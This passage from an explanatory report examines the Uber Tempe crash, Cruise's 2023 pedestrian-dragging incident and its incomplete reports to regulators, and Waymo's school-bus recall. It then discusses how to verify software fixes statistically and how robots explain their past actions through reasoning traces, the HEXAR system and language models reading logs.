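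However, the rerun does not show which change caused the different result. The September version included changes besides those the NTSB describes. It also began braking long before an emergency arose, so the new emergency settings did not affect the result. Uber could have separated the effects by adding the changes to the old software one at a time. It could also have checked that the old software reproduced the original failure. The NTSB does not report either test, or any independent attempt to repeat Uber's rerun.

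Uber's engineers had also known about the crash for six months by then and had presumably tested their software on it. Success in this case is weak evidence that the software would recognize someone pushing a stroller on another street. Rerunning one dangerous encounter also cannot measure false alarms. That would require data from many hours of ordinary driving.

Volvo ran a different simulation of what its own emergency braking would have done if it had been on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her speed and angle, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the system could normally reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43 mph, that would leave an impact speed of at least 13 mph.

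Thatcham Research, a British organization that tests vehicle safety, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This test is better evidence than either simulation because it used real sensors and brakes.

### The driver and the company

The software's decisions explain why the car did not brake by itself, but Uber relied on the safety driver to act in an emergency. The NTSB examined her conduct through separate records. A camera inside the car showed that she was looking down toward the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

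The driver told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that drivers used to report software problems, but its log contained no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Investigators could check her explanation only because other systems had recorded what happened, and the same is true of a machine's explanation.

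The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The real figure was probably higher, because the agency appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time before impact. A car braking to a stop covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time.

The company's failures began well before the crash. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says Uber's self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees and a technical safety team, but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. In fall 2017, Uber cut the staff in each car from two to one. The second person had recorded unusual events and could also have noticed a hazard or a distracted driver.

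Uber already had the recordings it needed to detect phone use, but supervisors rarely watched them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviews of the videos identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

Uber also had good reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber's driver training covered such encounters. The company could probably have found the missing goal by checking how the software had classified these jaywalkers and predicted their paths.

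### Responsibility and the end of the program

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

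Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that this ranking does not fit the NTSB's own analysis. The agency explained that people are poor at monitoring reliable automation, and this driver had completed the route dozens of times without a crash, yet it still ranked her first. The objection is reasonable. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, but so would software that recognized Herzberg in time, and Uber was responsible for both the software and the driver's supervision.

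According to *What's my role?* (2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber closed its Tempe test site in May 2018. In December 2020, it agreed to transfer the Advanced Technologies Group to Aurora Innovation, another developer of self-driving vehicles, and took a stake in Aurora. Uber no longer develops its own self-driving cars.

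## Software changes after robotaxi incidents at Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo have both run driverless taxis, and both changed the software across their fleets after their cars endangered people. Cruise, a San Francisco company majority-owned by General Motors, made its change in 2023 after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's data showed what had gone wrong, but the company at first left the dragging out of its reports to regulators. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, updated its software in 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Its cars have continued to pass stopped school buses since the update, and a federal regulator is investigating whether the update worked.

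### The collision in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing 5th Street against the signal paused in front of a Nissan. The driver hit her without braking and later fled, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise commissioned two investigations and filed them in January 2024 with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi services (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined what the car did. The timeline below comes from Exponent.

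| Seconds from the car's impact | Speed (mph) | Event | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits the pedestrian | Predicts that neither will enter its path |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan | Tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane | None |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software detects something ahead | Starts to brake and steer right |
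| 0 | 18.6 | Car hits her | Records a side collision |
| 0.23 | – | Front left wheel runs over her | Anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | 0 | Car stops for less than 0.1 seconds | Prepares to pull over |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | Car moves off and drags her | Carries out the pullover |
| 3.8 | – | Her body resists the car's movement | Traction control activates |
| 5.8 | – | One rear wheel has turned out of step with the others | Treats this as a malfunction and orders a stop |
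| 8.8 | 0 | Car stops for good | – |

Before the first impact, the software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and its predictions were consistent with the two colliding. But it checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi did not slow down.

Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. She landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. But the car then drove on, dragging her, whereas an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked what had happened first.

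### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this collision, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The software instead chose to pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic, which was a response for less severe collisions.

This happened because the software misjudged which side of the car had been hit. It relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision.

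When Cruise's software chose its response to a collision, it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a person, so the changing classification did not affect the pullover. Changing classification was central to the Uber crash in Tempe.

The map also contained an error. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for a pullover, but the map mislabeled the edge of that lane. As a result, the software did not register the location as acceptable and drove on. Exponent calls the software's location error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. By this account, a correct map might have kept the car still even though the software had misjudged the impact.

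The car finally stopped because its software detected that one wheel had turned differently from the others and treated this as a malfunction, not because it recognized a person. One of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because the software could drive up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

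### What the recall changed

The day after the collision, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case". The driverless cars kept running until 26 October, two days after California suspended the company's permit.

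The recall followed in early November and covered 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that it spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. It concluded that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path, and that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

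Exponent's findings suggest at least three possible repairs:

- locate impacts more accurately
- stay put after any collision with a person, whichever side of the car it involves
- correct the map

Cruise describes the remedy only as an update to the collision detection software, so outsiders cannot tell which of the first two repairs it chose, or whether it also corrected the map. The second repair would work even when the car misjudges the location of an impact, but it would also leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor collisions. Cruise gives no figures for that side effect.

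Rerunning the recorded collision tests this change fairly well, because the new software has to make only one different decision, to remain stopped. It gives much weaker evidence of how the software would respond to a person who falls at another angle or in front of another part of the car. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless rides resumed, so the update never had a long trial on the road.

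### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed any regulator in detail. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that night. At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had apparently moved one or two car lengths with the woman beneath it. He inferred this from data the car had sent to Cruise's remote assistance center. A 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras had been available since 2:14, but no employee was notified until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed the movement.

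Later that morning, a team prepared to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The team's preparation notes described the car's movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the full video and wait for questions, but Wood's internet connection kept failing. NHTSA officials never saw the whole video clearly, and nobody told them about the dragging.

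Cruise next briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Most of the Cruise employees who attended recall showing the full video, but the DMV says the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. That afternoon, Wood played the video without problems to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. The officials noticed the car's second movement and asked about it, and Cruise confirmed it.

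The written reports to NHTSA were also incomplete. The rules require a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the lawyers who revised it did not add that detail. The second report, a week later, said there were no updates. Only the third, on 3 November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward. Cruise's press staff had meanwhile told reporters that the car stopped immediately after hitting her, and some kept saying this after they knew it was false.

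The CPUC had a similar experience. In a declaration (CPUC, 2023), one of its analysts said a Cruise employee told her by phone that the car had stopped immediately. She said he did not mention the pullover or offer a video. The employee says he did offer one, and internal messages from later that month support his account. Cruise sent the CPUC the video on 19 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and a fixation on correcting news reports that wrongly said the Cruise car had caused the accident. It found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

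| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless operations |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra oversight |
| November 2024 | U.S. Attorney's Office | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise said that it was "gratified" to have settled and that it had improved its leadership, processes and culture. Its new management had already written to the regulators that "we deeply regret our failures". Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*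 (2024). The fines totaled about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million that SFist (2024) reports Cruise paid the injured woman.

### Who could check Cruise's explanation

NHTSA discovered the omissions because it had asked for the video. Cruise sent the video at 1:40 p.m. on the day after the collision, about an hour before it filed the incomplete first report. The written reports alone would have given NHTSA no sign of the dragging for a month. Under its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise also had to summarize any software update it expected to affect how the cars drove.

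The video shows that the car drove on, but checking why requires the software's own data, because the side-collision error and the map error appear only there. Exponent reviewed those data frame by frame at Cruise, with the company's viewing software and help from its engineers. Exponent warns that it could not guarantee the accuracy of what Cruise supplied and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

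The public has even less information, because Cruise redacted much of Exponent's report, including many details of how the software chose its response. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. But Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the car did, which would have left about two seconds to spare. There may be a good explanation, but readers cannot find it in the redacted version.

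*Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) objected to a settlement based only on reports that Cruise had commissioned, saying that neither was complete or accurate. It asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to set standards for access to full video and audio. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel, which wrote one of the reports, represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The CPUC still accepted a modified settlement and, according to SFist, rejected calls for an independent investigation.

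### Waymo's cars and school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around such a bus. Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

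The Austin school district had evidence from cameras on its buses, so it did not depend on Waymo to learn what the cars had done. In November 2025, the district told Waymo that five of the violations had happened after the company said it had updated the software. The footage could show that a car had passed a bus, but not whether the software had missed the lights, misread them or decided that the car could go.

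Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating all the affected cars on 17 November 2025, and it filed the formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). The fault could cause a car to pass a school bus after slowing down or stopping for it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*). The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened its own investigation in January 2026.

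On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet. The query will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public. As of early December 2026, NHTSA has made no finding. Waymo responds that it has received no school bus citations since March.

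Violations continued after the update, but it may still have made them less frequent. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the three months of school before the update and 60 in the eight months of school after it. The monthly rate would have fallen from about 13 to 7.5, even though most of the incidents came after the update. If Waymo's cars were also driving more by then, the rate per school bus encountered would have fallen further. On the other hand, publicity may have made people more likely to report violations, which would make the update look less effective than it was.

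Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret. Some violations may not have been detected or cited, and the period since March includes the summer vacation, when few school buses run.

### Counting encounters before and after the update

The best measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car passed illegally. An encounter would count only if the bus had its lights flashing or its arm out, on a road where the law required the car to stop. Austin's 19 violations would be a rate of 1 percent if the cars had 1,900 such encounters, but 0.1 percent if they had 19,000.

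The number of encounters needed to check whether an update worked depends on the violation rate before it. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of *n* encounters without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to about 5 percent when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. So after 300 encounters without a violation, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100.

| Rate before the update | Encounters without a violation to show a lower rate | To show a rate at least ten times lower |
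|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

These figures assume that the old rate is known accurately and that encounters are independent. If a car passes the same easy bus stop every morning, 300 encounters there provide little evidence about other streets. The encounters before and after a software change should therefore include similar mixes of roads, lighting and directions of approach.

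Showing an improvement takes more data if some violations continue, as they have at Waymo. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, an investigator would need about 4,700 encounters with buses from before the update and another 4,700 from after it. The investigator would have to start counting again after each further update that changes how the cars respond to buses.

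Cruise could hardly have tested its fix by counting injuries on the road. The San Francisco collision was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. If the true rate were one injury per five million miles, the fleet would have had to drive about 15 million miles without another to show that the rate had fallen. Cases where a pedestrian falls onto the road in front of the car are rarer still, so the only practical way to test a fix for them is with simulations and staged collisions using dummies.

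Waymo's cars encounter school buses often enough for the company to count the encounters, and it can also rerun recorded ones with the new software. If a car stopped and then drove on, a rerun can show whether the new software would have kept it stopped at that moment, but not whether the car would have waited until the bus folded its stop arm. Waymo would need to stage tests with a real bus to find that out.

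Waymo is in the best position to count the encounters, but searching its logs for buses that the software recognized would miss some of the most important cases, those in which the software failed to recognize the bus or its lights. The buses' own cameras could capture these cases. If school districts gave NHTSA the times and places of their stops, and Waymo gave it the cars' routes, the agency could find the encounters without relying on either side's count of violations.

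## Robots that answer questions about their past actions

Investigators of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes depended on the companies to explain why the cars acted as they did. Some research robots can answer such questions themselves. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation at a series of waypoints. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, the rover detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. Its operator then asks, "why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?"

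A robot could answer a question about its past actions by looking up the answer in a trace of its own reasoning, passing the question to a program that specializes in explaining navigation, or giving its logs to a language model. These designs require different records and lead to different errors.

It is harder for a robot to explain why it is going to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B than to explain only why it is going to C. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, place "instead of" questions on the top step of a three-step ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. A robot can explain why it is going to C from its current plan and what it knows about its surroundings, but to explain why it did not go to B, it also has to work out what would have led it there.

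People who ask a robot why it did something often don't say what they expected it to do instead. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a collection of questions that people would ask a household robot, only 28 percent of the why-questions included an alternative. A rover asked "why did you go to C?" has to infer whether the operator expected it to go to B, wait for an obstacle to move or turn back.

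### Answering from a trace of beliefs, goals and plans

The rover in the waste store would make its main decisions with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program with goals, explicit beliefs about the world, and plans that programmers wrote in advance. Each plan has a trigger and a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the agent can use the plan. *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) presents a prototype that explains the actions of such agents.

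Their software records an event whenever the agent changes a belief or goal, finds a guard to be true, selects a plan or acts. For the rover, the trace might include these events:

1. A sensor reading creates the belief that there is an obstacle between A and B.
2. The agent looks for plans that this belief triggers.
3. It finds that the guard of one plan, "the path to C is clear", is true.
4. It selects that plan.
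5. It carries out the action "go to C".

The software answers the question by working backwards from the action. It finds the most recently selected plan that included "go to C", then the guard and the trigger that led the agent to select it. It stops there unless the operator clicks on a reason to see what led to it. A dictionary written for each application translates the agent's internal symbols into ordinary sentences.

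A robot may work on several tasks at once, so each task has an identification number. Without these numbers, the software could explain the move to C by citing a plan for reporting radiation levels, just because the agent selected that plan at about the same time.

The trace stores changes in the agent's beliefs and goals, not a full snapshot of its state at every step. The software can rebuild the state at any moment from those changes, and some of the same researchers found in earlier work that storing only the changes avoids most of the loss in performance. The trace is still far too long for most operators to read. One printed excerpt has seven entries about a single goal, "the robot is holding rubble".

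The program that makes the decision also writes the trace, so the explanation is usually faithful. But it can still mislead the operator if the robot's belief was false, for example if the obstacle was only a cloud of steam. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching an image of the obstacle to the answer so that the operator can check. They would use machine learning only for narrower tasks such as classifying images, so the trace would show that the camera software reported an obstacle, but not why.

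The answer can also leave out the deciding factor. Suppose the paths to C and D were both clear, and the program had a plan for each, with the plan for C first. By default, the agent picks whichever plan comes first. The explanation would give the clear path to C as the reason, although the path to D was just as clear. An operator who wanted the rover to prefer D would not learn from this what to change.

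Luckcuck and colleagues also want operators to be able to ask about actions the rover has not attempted, such as "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The agent would run its reasoning on that instruction without moving and might answer that X is too close to a storage drum. A safety inspector could test rules one by one this way before the rover enters the store. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented this design when they described it in their 2022 paper.

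Koeman and colleagues built their system and tried it on a program that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig, but they did not formally evaluate it. The program's developers said the explanations would be useful to the drone's operators, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than the operators' own opinions would be.

### Removing the reasons that apply to both choices

Koeman and colleagues left "why not" questions for later work. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends a similar method to questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?" The method uses "instead of F" to filter out reasons that do not help explain the choice between X and F.

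In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from the kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann, the colleague with the office coffee machine, was out
- it preferred its own card to someone else's
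- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two reasons remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. The other four would have been equally true if it had borrowed one. Similarly, the rover would not mention its mission to measure radiation, because it had the same mission when it was heading for B.

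When the operator doesn't name an alternative, the method checks every action the agent could have taken at that point and keeps any reason relevant to at least one of them. The answer is therefore longer than if the operator had named a specific alternative.

Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive explanations for 1,000 randomly generated agents. Once the full explanations had more than about ten parts, the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same length on average. That is a considerable advantage for a robot with hundreds of plans, provided the explanation compares the robot's action with the alternative the operator had in mind.

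### HEXAR sends the question to a specialist

Many robots split decisions among separate modules for planning, navigation, speech and other functions, and a method that explains one module well may be useless for another. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each module its own explainer and adds a selector that chooses which explainer should answer.

They tested HEXAR on a TIAGo robot that helps people at home. Its five explainers work in different ways:

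| Module | How the explainer finds the reason |
|---|---|
| Task planning | A language model reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation logs, after a filter removes repetitive entries |
| Asking people for help | A causal model finds what would have changed the outcome |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that an utterance took too long |
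| Pizza recommendations | A statistical method ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice |

The selector first checks the most recent plan. If a step failed, it sends the question to the explainer for that step, however the question is worded. If the plan was invalid, it sends the question to the planning explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the question.

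The robot has to record its plan, the outcome and timing of each step, and whatever each explainer needs, such as logs and parameter values. HEXAR uses data that the robot's modules already produce, so developers can add it without changing the rest of the robot, but it cannot explain anything those modules do not report.

For the rover in the waste store, which component answers depends largely on how the software records the change of route. If it records the trip to B as a failed navigation step, the navigation explainer will answer and probably find the obstacle in its logs. If it records the detour as normal, the language model has to classify "why did you go to C?" as a question about navigation or planning.

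### How accurate HEXAR's explanations were

The developers created 20 situations, such as a blocked path, a plan with a missing step and a person who refused to help. They ran each with three versions of the instruction and asked three questions about every run, from "What happened?" to more specific ones. This gave 180 explanations from HEXAR and 180 from each of two alternatives. One alternative was a single language model with access to the same information. The other ran all five explainers and had a language model merge their answers.

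Three of the researchers judged the explanations against the known cause, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Result | HEXAR | All five explainers, merged | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Included the root cause and nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

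The merged answers usually included the root cause but often added something false. In one run, the robot could not fetch coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disabled autonomous navigation. Both HEXAR's answer and the merged answer included this reason, but the merged answer added that the plan was wrong because it skipped the kitchen. An operator who believed this might have tried to fix a planner that was working correctly.

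HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. In the exception, the planner had left out a trip to the living room, and the user asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" The selector sent this to the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information. The selector could make the same mistake with any question about why a robot went to one place and not another, including the waypoint question.

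The comparison may exaggerate HEXAR's advantage. Eight of the 20 situations involved asking people for help, and the single language model did especially poorly on these. It was competitive on navigation and planning, so a test with more navigation problems could have produced a smaller gap. The developers also chose the test's failures and wrote the navigation explainer's instructions, which list possible failures, whereas a robot in someone's home will eventually fail in a way that nobody listed.

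The rule for failed steps also has a weakness. If the planner sends the rover to a waypoint it cannot reach, the navigation step fails, so the navigation explainer answers. It may correctly report that the path was blocked, but the error was in the plan. Love and colleagues acknowledge that their explainers depended little on one another and suggest that future versions could query each other.

### Language models that read the logs

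A language model can answer almost any question about a log without separate explanation software. The robot needs to record events in a form the model can read, and the developers have to decide how much of the log to include in each prompt. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes prompts that contain the robot's activity from the past five minutes. With such a prompt, the rover could explain a detour it had just made, but answering a question after lunch about the morning's patrol would require a search of older records.

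*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that guides its user and generates explanations while it walks. The software combines several camera frames with the upcoming waypoints before each call to the language model. Combining 30 frames at 10 frames a second, for example, would give one explanation every 3 seconds. Longer intervals reduce repetition but make it harder to tell which observation led to a turn.

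If a model receives only the observations and the route, its explanation of the robot's decision is a guess, as with the warehouse robot's event log. In a 2025 study of behavior trees, Love and colleagues tested whether language models could find the true cause of a decision. They simulated a robot that runs memory exercises with a user. In each run, they changed one of the user's characteristics, such as attention or memory, and asked the models why the robot had behaved differently from usual. They gave the models the complete record, a full description of the decision rules, and examples of correct explanations. They requested one reason in some prompts and several in others.

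| Model and prompt | Runs that found the altered characteristic | Stated reasons that were genuine causes | Runs that cited a nonexistent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, one reason | 6% | 4% | 188 of 190 |
| Phi-4, several reasons | 20% | 22% | 161 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, one reason | 45% | 59% | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 53% | 53% | 31 of 179 |

Replaying the decision with changed inputs found the altered characteristic every time. Comparing the models with replay is a little unfair, because replay returned about ten reasons per question on average and succeeded if any of them was the right one. A model that could give only one reason might name a different genuine cause and still fail. The share of stated reasons that were genuine causes is a fairer measure, but the models' best result was only 59 percent. When the models named a genuine cause, they often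 gave the wrong value for it, perhaps because they could not find the right entry in a long record.

Both models are small enough to run on one computer and are now old, so these results are a poor guide to what the best models can do. *F4R* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.5 on 80 recordings of a robot attempting tabletop tasks. People had labeled each recording with the earliest step that went wrong and its cause, and the model had to match both. It succeeded in 69 cases, or 86 percent. A second try added five more, but this would help an operator only if they could tell that the first answer was wrong. In all six remaining cases, a small change in the camera's viewpoint or the lighting led the model to a wrong answer.

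This test shows that a newer model can diagnose physical failures well from video. It does not show that the model could explain a robot's choice, because video often shows what a robot did wrong with an object but does not show why it chose waypoint C.

The cause of a failure is harder to find in a long log. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed runs by software agents, each with a human label for the step that caused the failure. The best method found the exact step in 24 percent of the runs, compared with 13 percent for the strongest existing method using the same model. According to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), models tend to settle early on a plausible diagnosis and leave important evidence unread. When a program made the models keep searching, some smaller models outperformed larger ones from the same family.

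A plausible wrong answer can cause lasting harm. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), engineers who read AI-written reports on failed tests warned that a wrong conclusion could still influence an investigation after they had put the report aside. They expected to need experience with the reports to learn when to rely on them.

### Limiting what the language model has to infer

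Developers can reduce these errors by letting another program find the reason and using the language model only to phrase it. HEXAR does this when it explains why a request for help failed. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos and Ahsan (2026) take the facts from an ontology, a formal description of objects, events and the relations between them. The ontology produces a comparison of two events, and the language model turns it into a short explanation and adapts it to the user's feedback. The model can still distort a fact when it rewrites the comparison, but the explanation can be checked against the original.

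Robots can also label how they obtained each piece of information. The event log in *Skeptic* (2026) distinguishes the robot's own readings, observations from a depth camera, and inferences from those observations. It marks the diagnosis that a gripper closed on nothing as an inference and keeps the supporting measurements. For the rover, "surface detected at 1.8 m" would be an observation, and "obstacle between A and B" an inference. An operator or a language model could then check the inference against the observation.

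*The Car Can Explain!*, by Sussman and Kagal, describes software that analyzes car logs containing only measurements, without a language model. The software first smooths the readings, finds when the driver braked, and checks whether the car then slowed down. It then uses models of the car's parts and of the forces on the wheels to explain events such as a skid. This works because physical laws connect the brakes to the wheels. A robot that goes to C because of an obstacle near B has to record its decision rule, since no physical law connects the obstacle to the trip.

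### Using the history to change preferences

Operators who understand an answer may still disagree with the decision. A self-adaptive system changes its own configuration as conditions change, usually by weighing goals such as speed, cost and reliability. In a history-aware design, it stores each decision with the conditions and weights it used. Operators can search this history for a pattern, see why the system made those decisions and then change the weights.

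Suppose the rover can reach the site of its next reading through B, which is slow, or through C, which exposes its electronics to more radiation. It gives each route a penalty for radiation and another for delay, multiplies each penalty by its weight, adds the results, and takes the route with the lower total. The two weights always add up to 1.

| Route | Radiation cost | Delay cost | Total with radiation weight 0.7 | Total with radiation weight 0.8 |
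|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Through C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

With a weight of 0.7, the rover goes through C. The operator might accept this after looking at a single trip. But a search of the past month might show that the rover took the higher-radiation route on 18 of 20 patrols, and that the totals were close each time. The operator could then raise the radiation weight above 0.75, where the rover would switch to B.

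The operator can also use the stored costs to recalculate all the other decisions from that month with the new weight. This could show that the rover would become much slower in a part of the store where radiation hardly matters. As with any replay, the recalculation is reliable for each individual choice but not for a whole patrol.

Operators could also use explanations from belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents with preferences to adjust those agents. Winikoff's explanations include statements such as "I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee", which identify a preference the operator could change. An explanation that gives only an obstacle is less useful because it doesn't identify such a preference.

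### What people say about the explanations

Winikoff also tested whether explanations affected people's opinions of a robot. Participants recruited online were randomly assigned to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Of the 161 people who responded, 104 remained after checks for attention and consistency, about 35 per group. The study measured participants' trust and their confidence that the system had acted correctly. For those who received explanations, it also measured how they judged the explanations' quality and level of detail, and how well they felt they understood the system.

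| Measure | Contrastive compared with full | Explanation compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Higher for both systems | No significant difference |
| Confidence that the system acted correctly | Higher in 2 of 6 scenarios | Lower with full explanations in 2 of 6 |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher in 1 of 6 scenarios | Not measured |
| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Not measured |

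Explanations therefore did no better than no explanation. On a five-point scale, people who received no explanation had a median trust of 3.33 in the pancake robot and 3.5 in the drone. With contrastive explanations, the medians were 3.5 and 3.67. With full explanations, they were 3.0 and 3.17, both lower than either median for no explanation, though the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which robot.

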